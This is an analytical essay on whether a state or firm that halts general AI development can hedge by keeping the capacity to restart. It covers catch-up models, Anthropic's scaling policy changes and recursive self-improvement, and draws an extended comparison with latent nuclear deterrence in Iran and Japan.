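A leader that finishes at month 39.6 beats only the follower in the first row. The follower in the second row finishes two and a half months before the leader, even though it still borrows most of its early progress and its own research is worth only about 7 per cent of the leader's compute. Real rivals could easily be that strong.

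Gan's model also assumes that the leader returns to full speed on the day it restarts, without having to rebuild a team or repair old code, and that it already has an Automated Coder when it halts. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for that milestone, and a state that stopped before reaching it would have further to go. In one respect the model makes the hedge look less effective, because it lets only the follower borrow, whereas a real leader that had fallen behind could learn from its rival.

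Who reaches the final milestone first may also be the wrong test. In the main scenario, the follower is ahead from month 12 until about month 38, and it could use its better systems during those two years. Gan accepts that the follower's breakout would not be decisive if only arriving first mattered, but treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader could also keep its lead by continuing general research at a low level. Borrowing from the leader can bring the follower closer but can't take it past the leader, so the leader only has to match the speed of the follower's own research. In the scenario this takes 0.86 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If the leader uses only 0.5 per cent, in a case where a quarter of the compute goes to safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

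This would suit an actor whose promise covers only deployment or large training runs, but a promise to stop research on general AI would forbid it. A leader at the minimum also ends up with almost no time left to catch up. The minimum rises quickly for stronger followers. By the same rule, it is about 9 per cent against the follower in the third row of the table. It is the full 50 per cent against a follower with equal compute, in which case the leader could not slow down at all.

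### What a year is worth

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group's Eli Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". This is effectively a hedge, although it covers AI research in general and lasts only as long as the lead allows.

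Lifland was replying to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the frontier but considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes that companies can build AI safely if they go more slowly, but Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years and that the American lead is far too short for that.

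In Lifland's view, a lead can give an actor enough time to negotiate but not enough for a long period of restraint. This is a problem for an actor that develops only narrow AI, because that restraint has no end date. Even in the generous 12-month scenario, the actor can pause once for about a year, and must then either restart or accept that its rival will pass it.

### Losing the help of general models

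A halted leader also loses ground because general models now do part of the work of building their successors. Gan's scenario accounts for this by assuming that research becomes ten times as productive between the first milestone and the last. A rival that continues gets better help as its models improve, while the halted leader has at best the model it stopped with. If the leader deletes its general models or forbids their use, it has no such help.

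This can shrink the response window by shortening the rival's catch-up time and by lengthening the leader's restart. In the worked example with a 12-month catch-up time, suppose the rival's models double the speed of its own research. Then *u* falls from 3.9 to 1.95, and the catch-up time falls to about eight months. A leader that needs six months to restart would have a window of two months instead of six. If working without its models lengthened the restart to nine months, the leader would have no window.

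The evidence on how much general models speed up research is mixed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its systems. Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

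Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes, since experiments still have to wait for chips. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) measures this more directly, with a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic does not appear to have declared that any model has reached it. Amodei wrote in November that AI cannot yet build its own successor without humans, though it may be able to soon.

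*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would sustain itself, tracing the loops through which better AI leads to better AI research. Each step in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. If a 1 per cent better model made research 0.8 per cent more productive, and each extra 1 per cent of research productivity improved the next model by 0.9 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement would lead to a further improvement of 0.72 per cent, and the effect would fade. On a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that today's loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also allow for AI that gets better at AI research benchmarks without improving at other valuable work.

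A restrained state would find it hard to tell when a rival's AI self-improvement had begun to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this turning point with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models. The paper shows that a developer can pass this point before its progress visibly speeds up, and can also progress quickly without passing it. A state that planned to restart when its rival visibly sped up might therefore restart too late.

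Lifland's forecasts suggest that even a short wait before companies may use a newly trained model to develop later ones would slow AI progress. In these forecasts, a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Companies under such a rule could still use their older models, so an actor that gave up general models entirely would be delayed more.

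The AI Futures Project expects a lag like this to slow progress most when AI is highly capable, and to slow it more if AI improves quickly. A state that gives up general models early therefore loses little at first. The loss grows as its rival's models improve, which is also when the state is most likely to need to restart general development.

A restrained state gives up the help of general models in developing AI, but several things limit this loss. If it has stored a general model, it can switch the model back on when it restarts development, so it goes without help only while it keeps its promise. If it has no stored model, it can use an open-weight model a few months behind the best. And if it classes code-writing systems as narrow, it keeps some of the help throughout, though its rivals may not accept that classification.

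### Actors with no lead

The discussion so far has assumed that the restrained actor is ahead. An actor level with its rival has no catch-up time, because the rival takes the lead as soon as it advances. The actor has only the time the rival needs to build a lead large enough to matter. Gan leaves open how large that lead must be and tries values from zero to 18 months. A level actor with a stored model and a working team might restart a few weeks late and stay a few weeks behind. One that needs a year to rebuild would be a year behind a rival of equal speed, unless it could borrow.

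An actor that starts behind falls further behind during a halt. Borrowing from the leader would help it recover some of the lost ground, because a wider gap leaves more to copy. With the numbers from the 12-month example, and assuming the leader continues at a steady speed, the gap added by the halt shrinks by half about every five months after the restart. About ten months after the end of a one-year halt, the actor would still be about three months' worth of progress further behind than when the halt began.

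But the restrained actor would only return to its old position behind the leader. As long as the leader advances faster than the follower could through its own research, the gap settles at a steady size and doesn't close. A country behind the frontier can keep its team and chips to avoid falling hopelessly far behind, which may be a sensible aim, but it can't expect to win a race with them. Its recovery also depends on the leader continuing to leak its methods and not finishing first.

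### When a firm's restraint depends on its lead

A company usually has much less time than a state. Amodei wrote that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's account of his essay. By Gan's equation, a firm three months ahead of a competitor with equal compute would have a catch-up time of about two and a half months.

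GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

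Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in a narrower case. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In a separate clause, Anthropic promises that if competitors can all show strong safety measures, it will match them, delaying if it has to. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

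Anthropic's earlier promise may have been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The new text makes that condition explicit, but it does not define a "significant lead", and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one. A company that follows this rule will stop holding back when its competitors get close, even if it has not solved its safety problems.

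In November 2026, while competitors continued, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but Lifland's group estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, with help from its existing models.

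## Did the ability to build a bomb quickly protect states that stopped short?

A capacity too slow to win a race could still be useful if it kept rivals from starting one. Governments have tried to use unfinished nuclear programmes in this way for decades. In March 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general, announced that his country would build atomic bombs if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it started making one depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Yugoslavia had no bomb, but it had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium, which bombs can use instead of highly enriched uranium.

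Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his 2024 book, with this threat. He calls the strategy latent nuclear deterrence. Fuhrmann thinks it works under certain conditions, which he tries to identify. Most earlier writers had argued either that it works or that it doesn't.

### Three kinds of threat

A threat deters only if it comes with assurance. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a gunman who threatens to shoot if you take another step must also persuade you that he won't shoot if you stop. Nuclear-armed states seldom struggle to give this assurance, since hardly anyone expects an unprovoked nuclear attack. A state that could build a bomb but hasn't finds it harder, because its rivals may suspect that it will build one whatever they do.

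In *deterrence by proliferation*, a state tries to deter a rival by threatening to build a bomb, but not to use it. The bomb's existence would itself punish the rival, by limiting its freedom to use force and adding to the risk of a nuclear accident. Voters might also punish the rival's leaders at the next election. Gamal Abdel Nasser made such a threat in 1961, when he said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. A government can also make the threat silently, by opening an enrichment plant.

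In *deterrence by delayed attack*, a latent state threatens to finish a bomb during a war and then use it. The threat is somewhat plausible because countries tend to consider nuclear weapons only when a war has dragged on. The United States first seriously tried to use its arsenal for leverage over Vietnam in October 1969, about four years after its combat troops arrived, and a latent state could build a weapon in that time.

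*Deterrence by doubt* depends on a rival being unable to rule out that a state already has the bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the commander of the American-led coalition, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Saddam Hussein might have a nuclear device. Saddam had ordered a crash programme in August 1990, hoping for a bomb by April 1991. Despite Schwarzkopf's fear, the coalition attacked on 24 February and freed Kuwait in four days.

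| Mechanism | Threatened punishment | Delay before it comes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | Owning a bomb | Certain | The punishment is mild, and rivals may expect it anyway |
| Delayed attack | Nuclear attack | Certain | Rivals may win the war first, or doubt the state would dare |
| Doubt | Nuclear attack | Perhaps none | It is the likeliest of the three to provoke a preventive attack |

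### Why the threats are weak

The delay before the bomb is ready weakens deterrence in several ways. To be deterred, an aggressor must foresee a weapon that its victim doesn't yet have, and Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought it imprudent to count on that much foresight from every government. An aggressor that does foresee the weapon may expect to prevent it by sanctions, bribes or bombing, or to win before it is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union took little more than a month to conquer Poland in 1939. People also care less about harm that comes later, especially politicians who may have left office by then.

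Fuhrmann makes this argument in words, but it can be put as a formula. The expected cost of aggression is

p × δᵗ × C

where C is the harm the punishment would do, t is the delay in years, δ is how much a cost one year away counts compared with the same cost today, and p is the chance that the punishment comes at all. Suppose an attack is worth 20 to the aggressor, its victim's getting a bomb would cost it 100, and δ is 0.8. If the bomb would follow within a month with a probability of one half, the expected cost is about 49, and the aggressor holds back. If it would take five years, and the aggressor has a good chance of stopping it in that time, p might fall to 0.2. The expected cost is then about 7, and the aggressor attacks.

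Nuclear retaliation would do far more harm, so the delay matters less. If it did the aggressor 10,000 units of harm, a one per cent chance of it in five years' time would still count as 33 after discounting for the delay, more than the aggressor would gain by attacking. The difficulty is making even a one per cent chance believable.

Both threats are harder to believe because carrying out either would also harm the latent state. A bomb programme costs a great deal of money, damages alliances and brings sanctions. A state can also carry out such a threat only once. South Africa is the only country that has dismantled nuclear weapons it built itself, so governments treat the decision to build a bomb as permanent and don't expect anyone to make it over a small quarrel.

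The threat can also start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered a preventive attack on a rival's nuclear plants. Two rivals that could both build a bomb quickly may also race to do so, each fearing that the other will finish first.

### When they should work

Fuhrmann's first condition for success is that the state can make fissile material, by enriching uranium or by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and that others know it can. This ability shortens the time needed to build a bomb more than anything else. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuges, and the seven that succeeded took fifteen years on average to build a large plant.

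A working plant is also a believable signal because a state spends money and loses goodwill by running one. Fuhrmann thinks that Belgium in the early 1980s could have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina. But Argentina was running an enrichment programme and Belgium had closed its plutonium plant years before, so other governments worried about Argentina and not Belgium. If that is right, unused capacity deters much less than capacity in use.

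He also argues that an advanced programme is harder to destroy. It has many sites, some perhaps secret or underground, and its scientists could rebuild after an attack. An attacker would also risk spreading radioactive material. He thinks this is why preventive attacks tend to come early, before the plants are running.

The stakes must also be high for the ability to build a bomb to deter other states. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody thought Japan would build a bomb in response. An invasion might lead it to build one, though, since governments have often begun weapons programmes after a major threat, as China did after its confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in 1954 and 1955.

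The last condition is restraint, which means convincing others that the state will build no bomb unless someone attacks or threatens it. A government can do this by joining and obeying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by avoiding work on explosives or test sites that only a weapon would need. Restraint lowers the risk of a preventive attack. Deterrence by proliferation is impossible without it, because a rival that expects the state to build a bomb regardless gains nothing by behaving well. But a state that convinces everyone it has no bomb gives up deterrence by doubt. Even when a state meets all the conditions, Fuhrmann expects the benefits to be small and unreliable.

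### What the statistics show

The theory came after a disagreement between two statistical studies. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) identified 31 countries that had been able to build a bomb at some time between 1939 and 2012, of which only 10 built one. They found that states with this latent ability were less likely to be the targets of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They described this evidence as preliminary.

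Two years later Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark tested latency against a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes and came to the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between latency and being the target of a violent dispute, but latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. They expected Iran's latency under the 2015 agreement to do more harm than good to its economy and security.

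In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) used a new database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries, ranging from laboratories to commercial plants. In one test, covering 1946 to 2010, he examined whether pairs of rival states voted more alike at the United Nations after one of them gained the ability to make fissile material. He compared the change in each such pair with the change over the same years in similar pairs where neither state gained it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between the pairs, such as an old border quarrel.

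The result depended on whether the newly latent state was racing for a bomb. If it was not, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar, and this lasted for at least six years. If it was, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar. Fuhrmann reports the same division elsewhere. Restrained latent states had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build bombs. Unrestrained ones deterred less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

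| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Being targeted in militarised disputes | Less likely for latent states |
| Mehta and Whitlark | Violent disputes, sanctions and other outcomes | No deterrence, more American sanctions |
| Fuhrmann | Similarity of rivals' votes at the United Nations | 8 to 12 per cent closer with restraint, 10 to 32 per cent further apart without |

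The earlier studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different outcomes. A latent state could face fewer military threats but more sanctions, since a government wary of bombing a nuclear programme may well choose economic pressure instead. Latency might also discourage minor threats without discouraging serious attacks. And because only about thirty countries have ever been latent, reclassifying a few of them, or changing the year in which they became latent, could alter the results.

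Fuhrmann's later result suggests another explanation. A study that didn't separate restrained programmes from unrestrained ones could find a benefit, a loss or no effect, depending on the mix. At the midpoints of his ranges, restrained programmes gained 10 per cent and unrestrained ones lost 21 per cent, so the average effect would be zero if about two thirds of the programmes in a sample were restrained. This calculation uses United Nations votes, not wars, so it shows only that the explanation is possible.

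Selection bias is harder to deal with, because countries don't acquire enrichment plants at random. Those with dangerous neighbours have more reason to want the plants and would face more disputes with or without them, which makes latency look worse than it is. Countries on improving terms with their rivals, by contrast, can show restraint at less risk. If relations were already improving for some other reason, the estimated benefit of restraint would include part of that improvement. Difference-in-differences can't remove an influence that changes at the same time as the programme.

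United Nations votes are also only an indirect measure of physical safety. A state may vote more like its neighbour out of fear, or because both have changed governments. Fuhrmann regards the statistics as secondary to his case studies. He could code what a latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals thought it was doing, and even officials of the same government often disagreed about that.

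### Too little latency, or too much

A latent state may also want to extract concessions, such as aid, troops or the lifting of sanctions. Strategists call this *compellence*, whereas deterrence aims only to stop the other side from acting. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that states trying to win concessions from Washington by threatening to build a bomb do best with a moderate amount of latency.

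A simple calculation shows how the conflict between threats and assurance produces this result. The other side makes concessions to lower the chance that the state gets a bomb, so the state's leverage is the chance of a bomb if the other side refuses minus the chance if it agrees. With invented numbers, a state that has hardly any nuclear industry might have a 5 per cent chance of building a bomb after a refusal and a 2 per cent chance after a deal, a reduction of only 3 percentage points. For a state that can make fissile material, the figures might be 60 and 10 per cent, a reduction large enough to justify concessions. For a state that has the material and is working on the weapon, they might be 90 and 80 per cent. Its threat is the most believable of the three, but a deal lowers the chance of a bomb by only 10 points.

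Fuhrmann accepts the problem but thinks a state can do more about it, through treaties and by visibly avoiding weapons work. Volpe replies that once a state has produced fissile material, it can no longer use agreements to send a believable signal without giving up too much. Fuhrmann also predicts that states nearer to a bomb will generally have more influence, because they could punish an opponent sooner. Fuhrmann and Volpe agree about states with little latency but disagree about those with a great deal, as Iran had in 2023.

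The bargaining was milder between the United States and its allies. When South Korea tried to buy a plutonium plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to make clear to Seoul that the whole security relationship was at risk, so in that case the United States had the stronger threat. Yet Fuhrmann finds that, after a delay, the United States stationed more troops in allied countries that became latent. He interprets this as reassurance, meant to keep those allies from wanting their own bomb.

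### If nobody had a bomb

Latency might also work differently if no state had an assembled weapon. In *The Abolition* (1984), the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. An aggressor would know that war would lead to rearmament and then annihilation, so it would have no reason to start a war. No weapon could go off by accident or be launched on a false alarm. Schell compared this to chess players who have learned to call off the game four moves before checkmate instead of two.

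After the Cold War, people called such capacities *virtual nuclear arsenals*, and the political analyst Michael Mazarr became their leading advocate. He thought the threat to rearm could deter in much the same way as weapons do, with far less danger to humanity. In 1997 he admitted that the idea was still too undeveloped for anyone to make a final case for it.

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz believed that nuclear weapons had helped to keep the peace, and he thought virtual arsenals "at best a shaky deterrent". In a serious crisis, he argued, every state would hurry to rearm in case another exploited a brief period of superiority. The first to finish could threaten the others or attack them before they caught up. Some strategists had worried about such a race decades earlier, and Herman Kahn called it a "mobilization war".

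The danger depends largely on how long the first state to rearm would be the only one with nuclear weapons. If every state needed about a month and had hidden or protected its equipment, the first might be ahead by a few days, which is too short a lead to risk a war on. If one state needed a month and the others a year, it would be the only nuclear power for eleven months, and Waltz's fear would be reasonable. Mazarr's scheme therefore needs states to have similar rebuilding times and equipment that can survive an attack. It also needs inspections good enough to show when a state has started to rebuild.

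No group of states has disarmed and relied on the ability to build bombs to deter one another, so the evidence is indirect. Fuhrmann thinks his findings give some reason to expect that deterrence would continue in a disarmed world. But he makes an exception for a fast invasion that topples a government, like the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Being able to build a bomb would help against such an invasion only if the state were within days of having one.

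### Iran's threshold, 2018 to 2026

Iran, the most advanced hedger of recent years, is the hardest test of the theory. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran first responded with what it called "strategic patience", according to Asadian in *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*. In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most prominent general. Senator Lindsey Graham predicted that Iran would race for the bomb. Iran instead fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, with enough warning to help prevent American deaths.

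By October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, put the time at one to two weeks. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal had aimed for a year. Iran had already enriched some uranium to 60 per cent U-235, which is high enough for a crude device. American intelligence agencies nevertheless judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed to make a testable weapon.

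In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Eric Brewer, a former American counterproliferation official, draws on conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials to describe what happened next. He finds that Iran saw its position as an advantage for about six months. In November 2023 it sped up its production of 60 per cent uranium. The following January, the head of its atomic energy organisation said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. A former head of the organisation compared the country to someone who has made the engine and the gearbox of a car.

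Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly gave it some protection. Groups backed by Iran attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States struck back in late October 2023. The United States also persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and again in March 2024, because it feared that Iran would expand its nuclear programme or escalate in the region. But the United States already wanted to calm the Middle East, so Brewer calls it an "easy target" for this sort of pressure. The programme never restrained Israel much.

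Iran's open threats to build a bomb began in April 2024. On 1 April Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria and killed seven officers. On 13 April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, and Israel and its partners intercepted most of them. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, the officer in charge of protecting its nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine, that is, build a bomb. An adviser to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, repeated the warning in May. Brewer calls this deterrence by proliferation and says Iranian officials had never before openly threatened to build a weapon. Israel's reply was small. It destroyed air defence equipment near a nuclear site but did not attack the site itself, and Iran may have concluded that the threat had worked.

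#### From asset to liability

Over the following months Iran lost its other means of hurting Israel. In September Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had been Iran's strongest ally, and killed its leader. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. On 26 October Israeli aircraft destroyed all of Iran's best air defence systems and twelve of the machines it used to mix missile fuel. In December Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad fell from power in Syria.

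Iran relied less on the nuclear threat as its position got worse. An attack on its nuclear sites looked more likely in October than it had in April, so leaders who still believed in the threat should have repeated it, but they said very little. The head of the atomic energy organisation even explained how long it would take to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had come to see the threats as an invitation to attack, and that they feared having to carry them out or back down.

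Iran was secretly moving closer to a weapon. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence saw its scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that would be useful for a bomb. By July, American agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key weapons work. Around the end of the year, Iran reportedly began looking for a faster way to build a crude device. American officials did not believe that Khamenei had decided to build a bomb, but the research became a key reason for Israel's attack in June 2025, which hit nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders. The United States joined the attack and bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz.

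Brewer thinks American opposition is a better explanation than Iran's deterrent for why Israel spared the enrichment plants in October 2024. The Biden administration had urged Israel to stay away from nuclear sites, while the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, gave its approval for attacking them. Iran was closer to a bomb by then than in October, so fear of an Iranian bomb can hardly have been what held Israel back.

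On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time to bring down the government. They killed Khamenei and other leaders. Iran struck American bases and Gulf energy installations and used its control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 23 million barrels of oil and fuel had passed each day in early 2025. According to Asadian, by the summer of 2026 the strait had become Iran's main source of leverage, and Tehran was proposing rules that would give it more control over shipping there. Iran had replaced the threat to build a bomb with a threat to disrupt the world's fuel supply, which it could carry out at once. Continuing to use that threat is expensive, however, because Iran's own exports pass through the strait.

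#### What Iran does to the theory

Iran appeared to meet Fuhrmann's conditions. It could make fissile material, the stakes were enormous, and its leaders had not decided to build a weapon. Brewer concludes that by this standard Iran should have deterred an attack. He attributes the failure to a programme advanced enough to frighten Iran's enemies, combined with armed forces too weak to protect it. Israel probably also doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, and trusted its own intelligence services to detect in time any rush to build a bomb.

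Iran was weeks away from having the material for a bomb, but in June 2025 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, estimated that the weapon itself would take between a few months and a year. That left Israel time to attack first, so *p* was low in the formula for the expected cost of aggression. Because Israel suspected that Iran would build a bomb anyway, attacking added little to the expected cost and might reduce it. Each technical advance shortened the time Iran needed to build a bomb, but also strengthened Israel's suspicion.

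Fuhrmann could answer that Iran failed the test of restraint. In August 2026, after both attacks, he restated his conditions in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026). The condition about intent is that the state can reassure others that it isn't bent on arming, and Iran could not reassure Israel. This condition is stricter than having no decision to build, and much harder to check beforehand. If the only proof that a state has reassured its rivals is that they don't attack, the theory can explain any outcome afterwards but predict very little. It needs some independent sign of what the rivals believe, such as the assessments of their own intelligence agencies. In Iran's case, those agencies had judged that Khamenei had not approved a bomb, and the attack came anyway.

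The attacks also weaken the argument that running plants are too dispersed, deeply buried or radioactive to bomb. Fordow lies about 300 feet under a mountain, and Fuhrmann had used it as an example of a protected site. He was partly right, since Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent lay in tunnels that American bombs couldn't reach. But the attackers were willing to set the programme back without destroying everything, and to return eight months later.

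One war can't settle whether latency protects states in general. Iran was arming groups that attacked Israel, so it would have had violent enemies even without a nuclear programme, and its security collapsed mainly because it lost Hezbollah and its air defences. Still, the attackers in June 2025 largely targeted the nuclear programme and would have had much less reason to attack without it. Mehta and Whitlark's 2017 answer to the question of whether latency would help or harm Iran has held up well.

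### Why Japan drew so little alarm

Japan has a large nuclear industry and all the technology needed to make fissile material. The American Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could build a crude bomb within a year. Some analysts think two years is more realistic, and others say it would take less than six months. Journalists often call the country a screwdriver's turn from a bomb, which Fuhrmann considers an exaggeration.

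Japanese officials have sometimes presented this capacity as a deterrent. One former defence minister said it had "very great defensive deterrent functions", and another called it a tacit nuclear deterrent. An unnamed defence ministry official told an interviewer he thought Japan would start building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even one without a nuclear warhead. These remarks resemble what Iranian officials said in the spring of 2024, but nobody has bombed Japan's plants. In August 2026 Fuhrmann still named Japan, with Germany and the Netherlands, as one of the countries best placed to use latent deterrence. Few foreign observers, if any, think these countries are rushing to build a bomb.

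Inspections are one possible explanation. Japan has ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites. But Iran also belonged to the treaty and had inspectors, so inspections alone can't be enough. The two countries differ in what inspectors and intelligence services found. Iran ran a secret weapons programme until 2003 and hid an enrichment plant near Qom, which Western governments exposed in 2009. In 2024 it was still delaying an IAEA investigation into possible undeclared material. Other governments worry less when inspectors repeatedly find nothing and more when a state obstructs them.

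The American alliance probably matters more. It gives Japan protection that it would otherwise have to seek from a bomb, which makes its promise not to build one easier to believe. Fuhrmann regards the alliance system as a major reason why Japan, South Korea and West Germany did not acquire nuclear weapons. The alliance also makes the United States, which has the strongest air force and helped to bomb Iran, Japan's protector rather than a potential attacker. China or North Korea would risk a war with the United States by striking Japanese plants.

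Low suspicion of Japan's intentions is the explanation closest to Fuhrmann's theory, but it is partly a result of the other two. Governments trust Japan because its inspections have gone smoothly, its ally gives it little reason to want a bomb, and it doesn't arm militias against its neighbours. They would be more suspicious of an identical plant in a state that did arm them.

The same circumstances make it hard to tell whether Japan's latency has deterred anyone. China and North Korea have not attacked Japan, but they would have good reason not to even if it had no nuclear industry. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 although two nearby American allies had the capacity to build their own, probably because it was more worried about the United States than about either of them. Japan is therefore good evidence that a state can hold this capacity for decades without provoking an attack,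 but much weaker evidence that the capacity kept it safe, because the alliance would explain most of the peace.

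## Would the capacity to build general AI deter rivals or invite attack?

A latent nuclear state threatens to build a bomb if attacked. A state that has stored its general models can instead threaten to answer a rival's general AI with its own. Its main aim is to prevent the rival's breakout, though it may also hope to discourage an invasion. Deterrence by proliferation, by delayed attack and by doubt all have counterparts in AI, but some carry over better than others.

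### "If you build it, so will we"

The counterpart of deterrence by proliferation is the threat "if you build it, so will we". A rival that breaks out hopes to have general AI to itself for a while. If the restrained state resumes work on general AI, the rival gets a race instead, which is dangerous for both sides. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes this danger in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that competition already pushes AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences may grow as their systems improve.

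A threat to resume building general AI if a rival does so is easier to believe than a threat to build a bomb. A state that builds a bomb to punish a neighbour faces sanctions and strains its alliances, so it may decide not to follow through, whereas restarting after a rival's breakout serves a state's own interests. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, notes that governments have little temptation to back out of a threat when carrying it out serves them anyway. The delay before carrying out the threat is also shorter, since a state with a stored model might have it running within days.

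Some rivals may not need deterring. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", content to let American companies reach general AI first because it expects to make better use of the technology. Such a rival would have little reason to break out or to harm American laboratories, since it would be spying on them to learn their methods.

Deterrence by delayed attack transfers poorly from nuclear weapons to general AI. The defender would have to threaten to finish a general system during a war and use it against the invader, perhaps on its power grid or military networks. Even a one per cent chance of a nuclear attack can be a strong deterrent because everyone knows what a bomb does to a city, but nobody knows what a newly finished AI system could do in a war. Mueller expects armed forces to need more than a few years to absorb general AI after it arrives, and few invasions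 would last that long. If the invader already had general AI, the defender's system would also be weaker.

Rivals are easier to keep in doubt about AI than about nuclear weapons, because a secret general model needs no test explosion and leaves no radioactive traces. From outside, a data centre running one looks much like a data centre forecasting the weather. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, describes in Kreps and colleagues how such uncertainty could protect a country. If AI becomes very good at breaking into military software, commanders won't know whether an enemy has already penetrated their systems, and they will be less confident in any complicated operation. Fearon thinks this could make war slightly less likely if both sides were about equally exposed.

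But if a state encouraged this doubt, others could no longer trust its promise to stay narrow. A rival that suspected a hidden general model would have good reason to build its own, or to attack before the hidden one improved. Even if the doubt deterred an invasion, it would encourage the race that the state wanted to avoid. Of the three threats, only the threat to restart is worth making for an actor that wants others to stay narrow too.

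### Is second place worth having?

Restarting after a rival's breakout will often mean finishing second. If second place is worth nothing, the rival has no reason to believe the threat to restart. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes two views of an early lead. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, and only the speed is uncertain. In the second, general AI differs from earlier technologies, and the leader can use it to entrench its position permanently. RAND adds that the two camps often rely on competing intuitions and have no shared way to tell a temporary lead from a lasting one.

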